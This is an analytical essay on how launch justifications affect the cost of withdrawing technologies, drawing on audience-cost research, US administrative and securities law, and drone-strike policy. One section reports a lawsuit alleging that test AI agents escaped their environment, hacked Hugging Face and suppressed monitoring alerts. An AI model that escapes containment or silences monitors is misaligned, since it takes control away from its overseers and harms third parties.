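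The effect also worked in reverse. Participants judged a person who went against a moral belief less harshly when they had read that people in that person's culture changed their moral beliefs all the time. They were also more lenient towards a man who had opposed capital punishment but then voted for it, if he had happened to hear speakers make the moral case for it before the vote.

If surprise drives the judgement, a company can make a later reversal damaging without mentioning ethics. "This will cut fraud by half, and we are certain of it" could be as awkward to abandon as a speech about duty. A company could also give a moral reason more safely by saying at launch what would change its mind. These are inferences from studies that used stories about dessert and the death penalty. The researchers measured how hypocritical people seemed, not whether companies lost customers.

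### What participants could not see

Fritz thinks the experiments make changing one's mind look riskier than it is. In everyday life, people judge whether a change of heart is genuine by the speaker's face, what the speaker stands to gain, and how often the speaker has switched before. Participants in these experiments read a few lines of text, sometimes next to a stock photograph. With so little information, and given politicians' reputation for saying whatever wins votes, they may have assumed the change was insincere.

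The criticism's appeal to body language is weak, because people can tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, as Fritz acknowledges. Omitting what the speaker stands to gain is a more serious problem. Fritz suggests that participants might believe a leader who had something significant to lose by changing position. That describes a company withdrawing a profitable product, but not a politician moving towards the voters. Leaving out such details could therefore have exaggerated the penalty for a costly safety rollback. But details can also increase the penalty. If a company withdraws its product the week before a trial, people who know about the trial will be more cynical than people who don't.

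How easy an issue looks may also affect how harshly audiences react. In a 2016 experiment by Doherty, Dowling and Miller, which Fritz also discusses, participants were harsher about changes of position on issues they felt able to judge for themselves, abortion above all. Most people probably feel less able to judge a flaw in an AI model. That might make them more lenient towards a lab that withdraws a model, though a simple launch slogan could undo that leniency.

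Fritz writes only about political leaders and says that business leaders face different constraints. The most obvious difference is that voters regularly get a chance to remove a politician, while many people affected by a company's product have no comparable power over the company.

### Climate targets that vanished

Companies can miss or drop their climate targets when nobody reminds them of what they promised. In a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Jiang and colleagues examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. According to Lu (2025), one of the researchers, 88 of these firms (9%) missed their targets. Another 320 (31%) had targets that "disappeared", meaning that the firms stopped reporting progress or moved the goal into the future (Columbia News Service, *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025).

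The media covered only three of the 88 failures to meet a target. The researchers found no significant change in firms' stock prices, media sentiment or environmental scores after they missed their targets. Yet according to Trellis, firms had received favourable coverage and better ratings for environmental and social conduct when they set them.

This seriously challenges the idea that public commitments bind companies. A numerical target with a deadline is a far clearer commitment than most launch justifications, so if audience costs arose automatically, they should have appeared here. The evidence can't show whether investors overlooked the failures, had expected them or did not care. The press coverage suggests that many people never heard about them.

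However, a missed target is easier to hide than a withdrawn product, because users find out the same day a product is shut down and want to know why. No one lost a product they were using when the 2020 targets were missed. Quietly dropping those targets is more like continuing to sell a product but no longer mentioning the reason given for launching it. If hardly anyone notices that, but everyone notices a withdrawal, then a company that fears embarrassment has an incentive to keep the product even after the reason for it has failed.

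### One product, two announcements

The experiments and the climate targets are consistent if a penalty requires people who notice the contradiction, care about it and can punish the leader. Fearon already assumed an audience that could observe and punish. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs also require a free press, because the public otherwise cannot reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. Survey researchers tell every participant about the contradiction, so they don't test whether people would notice it on their own. They measure how much participants care, but seldom what they would do about it.

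Imagine a company launching a chatbot that answers medical questions. It could say, "Everyone has a right to medical advice, and it would be wrong to hold this back." It could instead say, "In our trial, this cut waiting times by a fifth, so we are making it available." Months later, doctors find that the chatbot misses early signs of stroke.

If the company withdraws the chatbot, users will notice whether the launch announcement was moral or practical. Fewer will remember why the company launched it, but reporters are more likely to find the moral announcement because it makes a better headline. Someone who rereads it may ask what happened to the right to medical advice. The practical announcement hardly conflicts with the withdrawal, because shorter waits were worth having while the chatbot seemed safe but don't justify missed strokes.

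If the company gave a moral reason for launching the chatbot, it should ideally explain the withdrawal by publishing the doctors' findings, with confirmation from outside experts. The worst explanation would be that the chatbot had become too expensive to run, since Kreps and colleagues found that audiences are especially harsh when a leader gives up a moral stance for practical reasons. If the company gave a practical reason for the launch, it could mention expense without much embarrassment.

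The people most offended by a broken moral promise may have the least power to punish it. Patients who can't afford a doctor might feel betrayed, but if they used the chatbot for free, they have no payments to stop. Hospitals that pay for it can cancel other contracts with the company, but they probably care more about the strokes it missed than about the reason the company gave for launching it, and may well be relieved by the withdrawal.

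Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company would lose 100 units if everyone noticed the contradiction, minded it and acted on it. After the moral announcement, 40% of people notice, half of those mind, and half of those who mind can act, so R is 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. After the practical announcement, 20% notice, a quarter of those mind, and half of those who mind can act, so R is 2.5. Suppose also that the chatbot is worth 80 units to the company and that withdrawing it would avoid 85 units of harm. The company then withdraws the chatbot after the practical announcement, because 85 is more than 80 + 2.5, but keeps it after the moral one, because 85 is less than 80 + 10.

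## When the law holds an organisation to its stated reasons

US courts hold government agencies to their stated reasons much more strictly than they hold companies. An agency must give reasons for its decisions and, if someone sues, defend each decision on those same grounds. A company can usually withdraw a product without justifying the decision to anyone, and faces legal trouble mainly if it says something untrue.

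### Agencies and the Chenery rule

The rule that holds US agencies to their stated reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC approved a plan only on condition that the managers gave up those shares at cost plus 4% interest. The SEC found no fraud, and said it was only applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

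The Court found no such principle in the earlier cases. The SEC's lawyers also argued, more persuasively, that managers have unusual power over the timing of a reorganisation and could use it for their own gain. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when making the decision.

Courts hold agencies to their stated reasons more strictly than they hold Congress or each other. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that courts regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. But Congress gives some policy judgements to agencies alone, and a court that supplied its own reason for an agency's order would be making that judgement itself.

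The SEC then reconsidered the case, wrote a new decision that drew on its experience of reorganisations, and reached the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. An agency can therefore replace its reasons by making a new decision, but its lawyers can't replace them in court. When an agency withdraws an approval, the Chenery rule applies to its reasons for the withdrawal. Its reasons for the original approval matter because of later cases about agencies that changed their minds.

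### How an agency changes course

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, tolerated isolated swear words on air for years, then began treating them as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Court said that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that its new reasons are better than the old ones. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people rely heavily on the old policy.

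*DHS v. Regents* (2020) shows how an agency can fail this test. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security decided to end a programme that allowed about 700,000 people without legal status, who had come to the country as children, to stay and work. It said the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary added policy reasons, which the Court disregarded because they came after the decision. The Court found the decision arbitrary because the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits, or how far people had built their lives around the programme. The department could have decided that other concerns outweighed people's reliance on the programme, but it had to consider that reliance.

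The most recent case involves a risky product, e-cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down 320 applicants who wanted to sell about 1.2 million such products. Makers of flavoured liquids objected that the FDA had changed its requirements after issuing guidance on how to apply. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of these objections, largely because the guidance had never set a clear test for the FDA to abandon. The Court added that even if the FDA had changed which devices it targeted, it had a good reason, since young people had moved from cartridge e-cigarettes to disposable ones.

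The FDA did worse on marketing plans. It had told applicants that the plans would be "critical" and then, "for the sake of efficiency", did not evaluate them. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error, and the justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the error was harmless. The error arose because the FDA had given a clear assurance, whereas its vague guidance had left it free to refuse applications. Snyder and Borghard found that presidents similarly protect themselves by making vague threats.

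E-cigarettes were on sale for years while the FDA held off enforcing the law. The Supreme Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). An agency can therefore probably remove a technology it has only tolerated more easily than one it has formally approved.

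These doctrines also protect safety rules, because they slow agencies that want to loosen restrictions as well as those that want to impose them. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned the road safety regulator's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone.

### Withdrawing approval of an insulin pump

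Suppose a federal agency approves an automatic insulin pump after 3,000 patients use it for six months without a dangerous overdose. The agency declares the pump safe. Two years later, 200,000 people use it, hospitals are reporting 100 overdoses a year, and the agency wants to withdraw its approval.

It should first say openly that it no longer considers the pump safe. Because this contradicts its own finding, it also has to explain why the finding was wrong. Here that is easy, because the trial was too small to reliably detect the overdoses. The hospital reports imply one overdose per 2,000 users a year, and the trial covered only 1,500 patient-years (3,000 patients for half a year each). At that rate, the expected number of overdoses in the trial was 0.75, and the chance of none was about 47%.

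The agency must also consider the patients who depend on the pump, since an abrupt switch could harm some of them, and should look at narrower measures, such as a lower limit on each dose. Finally, it must state in its decision every reason it wants to rely on. If it suspects the maker of hiding complaints but leaves that out, its lawyers can't use that suspicion later to defend the withdrawal.

If the agency had instead written at the start that the trial found no overdoses but was too small to detect rare ones, the hospital reports would not contradict that statement. The agency would still need good reasons for the withdrawal and would still have to consider its patients, but it would not have to explain why it was departing from its own finding. For agencies, then, the wording of a launch justification can directly increase the legal burden of a safety rollback.

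With 100 overdoses a year on record, the extra justification may take a few pages of statistics. With three ambiguous reports, it could take much more work, because the agency would have to explain why weak evidence now outweighs its own confident conclusion. The agency might wait for more evidence rather than risk losing in court. If a judge sets the withdrawal aside and the agency takes 18 months to redo it, another 150 people would suffer overdoses at the rate of 100 a year.

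Some of the burden would exist whatever the agency had said. The law under which it approved the pump may require a hearing before withdrawal, and patients would depend on the pump even if the approval had been only one line long.

### What companies tell customers

None of these cases applies to a private company's decision to withdraw its own product. The nearest equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so *In re OpenAI* (2024), in which the privacy group EPIC accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices, is a complaint to the FTC rather than a lawsuit.

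Most launch justifications give the FTC little basis for action. If a lab says "We are releasing this model because it will help doctors" and withdraws the model a year later, the withdrawal does not show that the lab lied about its motive. Nor does withdrawal change whether a factual claim such as "We tested this model on 10,000 cases" was true when the lab made it. Withdrawal can break a promise such as "Your subscription includes this model for life", but that promise is about availability, not the reason for the launch.

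A broken promise is most clearly deceptive when a company never meant to keep it, or goes on making it after its practice has changed. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public.

Withdrawing a product can also prompt an FTC investigation. In 2016 Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, shut down the Revolv hub, which customers had bought with a lifetime subscription. FTC staff investigated whether disabling the hubs was unfair or deceptive but took no action, partly because Nest had sold few of them and was offering full refunds. Nest had not acted for safety reasons, and FTC staff would presumably be at least as lenient with a company that had. If so, a company that breaks a promise of availability for safety reasons may pay little more than the refunds.

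### What companies tell investors

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, must show that a company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. The standard is stricter for the document a company files when it first sells shares to the public, where a false statement of material fact can make the company liable even if it honestly believed the statement. But under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about such documents, a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. A lab that writes "We believe our models are safe" is therefore much more exposed to liability if it omits that its own testers had told it otherwise.

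Boeing's case shows that liability tends to come from misleading statements about a product's safety rather than from withdrawing it. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC later alleged that an internal review had already identified a safety problem in the flight-control software and that Boeing had begun redesigning it. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The SEC charged Boeing over what it had told investors after each crash, including an April 2019 claim that there had been no gaps in the certification process. Grounding the aircraft sooner would not have violated securities law. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the charges, without admitting or denying them.

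A withdrawal can still set off a lawsuit, because the share price falls and investors ask when the company knew. Waiting tends to make that lawsuit larger. If a concealed flaw inflates the share price by $5, and each month investors buy a million shares that they still hold when the truth comes out, every month of delay adds $5 million to the possible damages. An executive who expects to leave within the year might prefer to wait anyway.

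A company that made honest claims and withdraws its product promptly therefore has little to fear from the FTC or its investors. The risk is greater if the claims were false, because withdrawing the product prompts people to re-examine them.

### Using a fix as evidence of fault

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. For example, someone injured by a product can't cite a later change to it as proof that the maker knew it was faulty. The committee that drafted the rule considered a fix weak evidence of fault, because careful companies also make changes after accidents that weren't their fault. Its more important reason was that companies might delay fixes if juries could hold those fixes against them.

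The protection has gaps. If the company claims that no safer design was feasible, the plaintiff can point out that the company later adopted one. The protection also covers only harm that happened before the withdrawal. If a company withdraws a feature on 1 June, someone harmed by it in May can't use the withdrawal to prove fault, but someone harmed in July by an old copy can.

In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court doubted the main rationale for excluding evidence of later safety fixes. It thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk more lawsuits and bad publicity, just to keep evidence of a fix from a jury. California's version of the rule therefore does not apply to strict product liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. The federal rule, Rule 407, has expressly covered product defects since 1997.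 Both positions rest more on reasoning about incentives than on data, so Rule 407 shows that lawmakers feared delayed safety fixes but not how common such delays are.

California's exception matters for AI because plaintiffs have brought important cases there. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a California state court, alleges that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, fed a man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025. It claims strict liability as well as negligence, and it quotes, as an admission, OpenAI's statement that the model's answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote that in April 2025 to explain why it was withdrawing an update. It had released the update that month, after the events in the lawsuit.

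Even in federal court, an explanation may have less protection than the fix itself. Rule 407 covers "measures", and many courts have admitted companies' analyses of what went wrong. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, a president who cited new information escaped the penalty for backing down, so a detailed account of the evidence is probably a company's best way to keep the public's trust. But that account is also what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to quote, so a company could respond by withdrawing the product and saying very little.

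Rule 407 also does not exclude earlier internal documents, such as an engineer's warning from before the injury, because they are not later safety measures. Nor does it stop regulators from investigating, or customers and reporters from treating a withdrawal as an admission of fault. According to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 as part of an investigation that led to a lawsuit.

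### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is suing under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the community at large.

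California Attorney General Bonta's complaint in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* relies on OpenAI's public statements about safety. He argues that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But he also accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and the nuisance claim could probably survive without the public statements.

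Those statements all describe how OpenAI tests its models, not why it launched them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions that were not on sale. Bonta is not accusing OpenAI of acting against its reasons for releasing a product, and his claims would not penalise it for withdrawing one. The order he wants would push OpenAI towards more restrictions.

The lawsuit shows that candour carries some risk. Boone writes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The California Attorney General's Office also cites OpenAI's admission to the office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But the office also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little, so silence would not have protected the company. OpenAI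 replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

Other plaintiffs compare OpenAI's conduct with its assurances. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of falsely telling users that ChatGPT was safe. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff cites OpenAI's abandoned promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research on advanced AI. Such cases make it more expensive to drop a promise of caution, so if anything they favour withdrawing a technology for safety reasons.

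### Who pays more for withdrawing

US law makes withdrawal harder mainly for agencies. The effect is strongest when an agency approved a technology with an unqualified finding of safety and now has only mixed evidence of harm. A company faces little legal penalty for abandoning the reason it gave at launch. It gets into legal difficulty when it learns of a flaw and keeps telling people the product is safe. Its liability grows the longer it does this, much as the audience cost in Fearon's model grows while a confrontation lasts.

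Legal liability for false assurances can make a company more or less willing to withdraw a product, depending on how likely it is to get caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing now would certainly expose the false assurances and cost the company 50 units in legal claims. If it keeps the product and someone else exposes the flaw later, the claims will cost 90. With a 40% chance of exposure, the expected legal cost of keeping the product is 36, so the law gives the company a reason to keep quiet. With a 60% chance, the expected cost is 54, and withdrawing is cheaper. Subpoenas, whistleblowers and outside testing raise the chance of exposure.

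## Armed drones: when the stated reason becomes a standard for critics

The rules that hold US agencies to their stated reasons have done little to restrain armed drones. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government had put on a kill list, sued to stop the killing. According to MERIP, a publication on the Middle East, a federal judge ruled that the father had no standing to sue and called the legality of the programme a "political question". A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. Critics who wanted to limit the strikes had to apply pressure in other ways, such as quoting officials' public arguments back at them.

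Those arguments came late. The first US drone strike outside Afghanistan hit a car in Yemen on 3 November 2002. The sustained official defence began more than seven years later, on 25 March 2010, when Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a meeting of international lawyers that the strikes complied with the laws of war. Zenko's *How the Obama Administration Justifies Targeted Killings* quotes a book by the journalist David Sanger, which says that President Obama ordered a major increase in strikes on Pakistan in 2009 and that government lawyers got the job of finding "an acceptable public justification" only about a year later.

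The official defence came years after the programme started, so it was a launch justification only in a loose sense. It can't explain why the strikes began or why they multiplied in 2009.

### The precision argument

John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, gave the fullest version of the defence in an April 2012 speech, which WAMC's *John Brennan Delivers Speech On Drone Ethics* reproduces at length. He argued that the strikes were legal, ethical and wise, and much of his case depended on three factual premises. The first was that drones kill fewer civilians than alternatives such as larger bombs or an invading army. The second was that they reduce or remove the danger to US personnel. The third was that a pilot at a safe distance, with good sensors, might see the target and any bystanders more clearly than someone in the area could.

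Brennan spoke of "surgical precision" and compared a terrorist to a tumour. He added that the United States was setting precedents for other countries, and that Obama had demanded "the highest possible standards". Such language gives critics a standard by which to judge the strikes. They can try to count the civilians killed, whereas a claim of legality is hard for outsiders to check when the evidence is secret.

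### Counting the dead

Nobody seriously disputes that drones protect their pilots. The other two premises are harder to assess, partly because people disagree about who counts as a civilian. In May 2012 the New York Times reported, in a passage that MERIP quotes, that the administration "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence later proved them innocent. If a strike killed ten such men, two known militants and eight who couldn't be identified, the civilian death count under that rule would be zero. An analyst who presumes that unidentified people are civilians would count eight, and one who keeps a separate category for them would report no civilians and eight unknowns.

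Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* points out that the White House eventually denied using the rule. Outsiders could not check the denial. If the rule existed, the precision argument was partly true by definition, since a strike on the wrong group of men would not have counted as an error.

In July 2016 the administration estimated that its strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Intercept's *Obama Worries Future Presidents Will Wage Perpetual, Covert Drone War* (2016) compares this with an estimate of 492 to 1,077 from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, which is about eight or nine times higher. Officials had intelligence and video of the strikes, while independent counts depended heavily on news reports. One independent database, according to Lawfare, lists the dead as militants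 when at least two news reports call them that. Members of the congressional committees that oversee the CIA thought the local reports behind such counts were often wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drone strikes in Pakistan have killed many civilians, study says* (2012).

In *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (2014), Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, explained why the official figures could be too low. Analysts watching aerial video often fail to recognise civilian casualties, especially where no troops can visit the site afterwards, and they sometimes misidentify the people they are watching. These errors make an official undercount likely but do not show how large it was.

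Lewis also compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan, using classified data from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Drone engagements (roughly, occasions on which a drone attacked) were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than manned ones. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes a further detail from the comparison, that when an attack did harm civilians, it harmed about the same number whichever kind of aircraft carried it out. Together, these findings imply that drones caused about ten times as many civilian casualties per engagement.

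Lewis's finding weakens the idea that drones are inherently precise. He blamed training and planning rather than the aircraft, so a better-run drone programme might do well. He also compared only drones and manned aircraft in one war, and even there the two may have had different missions. Brennan's claim was broader, since he was comparing drones with every alternative, including invasion, and often in places where the United States had no troops.

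Zenko and Wolf calculated in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* that a drone strike was roughly 30 times more likely to kill a civilian than an airstrike by a manned aircraft. They averaged three independent counts of strikes and deaths for drones. For manned aircraft, they used airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, with estimates of civilian deaths from the Pentagon, the United Nations and the monitoring group Airwars. The figure of 30 deserves less weight than Lewis's ten because the wars, the targets and the counters all differed.

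Zenko and Wolf's explanation is more useful than their ratio. They suspect that missiles often hit the person the operator aimed at, but that this person was not who the operator thought. If so, the weak point in Brennan's argument was its third premise, about information, because an accurate missile doesn't help when the intelligence is wrong.

The record on civilian casualties in Pakistan improved. Lewis found that about 8% of strikes there from 2011 onwards caused civilian casualties, with a sharp fall in 2013. Just Security's review of his study puts civilian deaths in 2013 at close to zero and criticises him for giving this too little weight. Officials' claim that drones were precise was more accurate in 2013 than when they first made it.

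### Near certainty and the critics

A government that makes an argument like Brennan's can later be pressed into an action because refusing would contradict what it said in public. This is called rhetorical entrapment. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described the process in 2001 to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from central and eastern Europe. Some members expected to lose from enlargement, but they had long presented the EU as a community open to Europe's liberal democracies, and the applicants' supporters shamed them by pointing to that promise. Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson argued in 2007 that such pressure can work without changing anyone's mind, as long as the opponent runs out of replies that the audience will accept.

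US drone policy looks like a promising case. Airwars quotes an interview from before the 2013 rules in which Obama promised only to be "very careful about avoiding civilian casualties". On 23 May 2013 he went much further, promising "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured" before any strike outside the Afghan war zone (White House, *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*, 2013). The written rules he had signed the day before also required a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and ruled out strikes where capture was feasible.

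"Near certainty" is stricter than "very careful", but the administration never attached a number to it. At the 8% rate Lewis found, the chance that at least one of ten strikes would harm civilians is about 57%. People can disagree about whether 92% confidence that a single strike will spare civilians counts as near certainty. The president could also keep the promise by limiting where it applied. *The Biden Drone Playbook*, a later review of the rules in Just Security, describes how the administration exempted its campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and later parts of Libya.

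Critics used the government's public statements to challenge it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, had sued for records on drone strikes in 2010, and a judge had let the CIA refuse to say whether it had any. In March 2013 an appeals court revived the case, reasoning that after public remarks by Obama, Brennan and others, the CIA could no longer plausibly deny having an interest in drone strikes. The ruling did not force the CIA to release any documents. Later that year, Human Rights Watch investigated six strikes in Yemen and concluded that they fell short of the policy Obama had announced in May, although the strikes had taken place before his speech.

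In August 2015 the speech, the White House's *Remarks by the President at the National Defense University* (2013), became an exhibit in another ACLU lawsuit, which sought the written rules. The administration published most of the rules a year later, shortly after releasing its casualty figures. Human rights groups had a low opinion of those figures, partly because the administration did not identify any strike in which it accepted that civilians had died.

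The critics' role in winning the limits is less clear. In a 2016 interview, Obama said the internal reforms "had less to do with" what the left and human rights groups were saying than with his own unease at how routine the strikes had become. Jurecic (2016), discussing the interview in *Obama’s Term-End Thoughts on Targeted Killing*, points to another motive. Before the 2012 election, officials had hurried to write stricter rules in case Mitt Romney won. They worried that a successor would have too much freedom, a concern that has little to do with avoiding self-contradiction.

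A president has reasons to deny that activists pushed him, so his account can't settle the question. The timing of the change is stronger evidence. *Double Standards* (2021) draws on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on Pakistan and on interviews with officials who had helped carry out the policy. It concludes that the near-certainty standard took effect around July 2011, almost two years before Obama announced it. Civilian deaths averaged about 12 a month until then and fewer than two a month afterwards. The share of the dead who were not civilians rose from 69% to 95%.

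The researchers chose July 2011 partly because a statistical test found a break in the casualty data around then, so the fall in deaths can't independently confirm that the standard caused it. The number of strikes also fell, from about five a month to three. Whatever the cause, most of the improvement came before the public promise. Koh had already spoken of minimising civilian casualties in 2010, so the wish to live up to earlier claims might have played some part. Another possible cause is a strike in March 2011 that reportedly killed many civilians, since *Weird Birds* (Schulman, 2018) mentions it as a time when senior officials showed concern about the programme.

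Entrapment explains the disclosures better than it explains the limits. The government's public statements weakened its case for secrecy and gave critics a standard to apply. The evidence suggests that the limits came more from officials' private worries.

### Limits that changed with the president

Schulman, who had worked in Obama's White House, reports that his team expected the rules to be hard for a successor to reverse because they were public, but the next president replaced them within a year.

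| Rules | Threat the target must pose | Protection of civilians | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Continuing, imminent threat to Americans | Near certainty of no harm | Senior officials, after review across agencies |
| Trump, 2017 | No such requirement | Near certainty kept in the general rules | Operating agencies, with less outside review |
| Biden, 2022 | Continuing, imminent threat to Americans | Near certainty of no harm | The president, except in self-defence |
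| Trump, 2025 | 2017 rules again | 2017 rules again | More freedom for commanders |

The 2017 rules dropped several limits but kept the one most closely tied to the precision argument. This could be a weak form of entrapment, since a government that still boasted of precision would have looked odd abandoning its promise to civilians. *The Biden Drone Playbook* attributes the decision more simply to the respected career officials who drafted the rules. It also cites reports of looser rules for Somalia, so the promise may have meant less in practice. In 2019 Trump revoked Obama's 2016 requirement to publish annual figures for civilian casualties from strikes outside war zones.

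President Biden restored most of the 2013 limits in October 2022. His administration introduced the policy without a speech. It published part of the new memorandum in summer 2023, according to Kokotakis (2023) in *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*. On 30 January 2025, ten days into his second term, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and brought back his own earlier rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*.

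In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a directive that gave commanders a wider choice of targets and reduced White House control over strikes and raids. A senior defence official told CBS News (*Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*) that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of civilian deaths.

In its report on 2025, the White House says the reinstated rules are the current framework for strikes on terrorist targets. It lists the use of force in six countries and in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, where US forces have attacked drug trafficking groups since September 2025. It describes those attacks as "precision strikes" and justifies them as self-defence. The report contains no figures for civilian casualties.

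Trump had never made Obama's promise, so he could drop it without contradicting himself and with little risk of a political penalty. Obama's team had overlooked this when they relied on publicity to bind a successor. But loosening limits on a weapon is the opposite of withdrawing it for safety reasons. These reversals show that a successor can easily abandon a public promise of restraint, but not that a public argument for using a weapon is equally easy to abandon, because neither president repudiated the argument that drones are precise.

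### A defence withdrawn in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military believed it had stopped a car bomb. Three days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous", although early reports suggested that civilians had died. On 17 September, after journalists traced the driver's movements and identified him as an aid worker, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had been a mistake.

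This case challenges the view that defending an action publicly makes it hard to back down later. The Pentagon retracted the claim in under three weeks, even though Milley had used moral language, which Kreps and colleagues found especially damaging to go back on. But the evidence was unusually strong, because reporters could visit the house, name the victims and obtain security camera footage, none of which is easy in a remote part of Pakistan.

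The Pentagon also gave up very little by admitting the error. In the rule H > V + R, V was close to zero, because the military kept all its drones and its authority to use them. The admission therefore shows only that R was bearable for one strike. The Pentagon would have risked far more by withdrawing the claim that drones in general are precise.

In an earlier case, by contrast, secrecy let officials abandon a false claim without having to defend or correct it. An October 2011 strike in Yemen killed al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son. According to MERIP, officials claimed that he was a 21-year-old militant until his grandfather produced a birth certificate. They then said they could not comment on CIA operations.

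The Kabul strike led to changes. Military investigations of that strike and of a 2019 strike in Syria found confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, which participants in the truck-valve experiment also showed. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered a review, and in August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce harm to civilians. The plan restricted how the military used its weapons but did not withdraw any of them. The near-certainty standard had not applied in Kabul, because the government classed Afghanistan as an area of active hostilities.

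### Why the strikes continued

The precision argument could make ending the strikes look like choosing more deaths. In his 2013 speech, Obama compared drones with conventional bombing, ground raids and invasion, and said that "doing nothing is not an option". If drone strikes killed ten civilians a year and raids on the same targets would kill 40, replacing the drones with raids would kill 30 more a year. Leaving the targets alone would save ten civilians, minus however many people those targets went on to kill. Whether ending the strikes seems to save lives therefore depends on which alternative people consider, and Obama's argument steered them towards the raids.

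An argument of this kind lowers H, the harm that withdrawal would avoid, and can even make it negative. A president who accepts the argument will keep the drones even without caring about consistency. AI labs make a similar argument when they claim that holding back a model leads to deaths.

Schulman's interviews with former advisers to senior officials fit this account. The advisers remembered careful debate about individual strikes but much less about whether the strikes worked or whether the United States could do nothing instead. One described drones as "a low-hanging-fruit answer to every problem". But that remark suggests officials chose drones because they were convenient, and they might have skipped the larger questions even if Brennan had never given his speech.

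When a government promises precision, people may also be more disappointed if its strikes kill civilians. In an experiment by James Igoe Walsh, which Schulman describes, people read about a US strike that killed civilians in Pakistan. Walsh had led some of them to expect fewer civilian deaths because the weapons were precise. They felt more regret and less satisfaction than those who had expected more deaths, although the outcome was identical. The effect was weaker when the strike came from manned aircraft. If voters react similarly, the argument that helps to keep drones in use also gives a president a reason to restrict them. But Walsh measured feelings, and people who feel regret don't always demand change.

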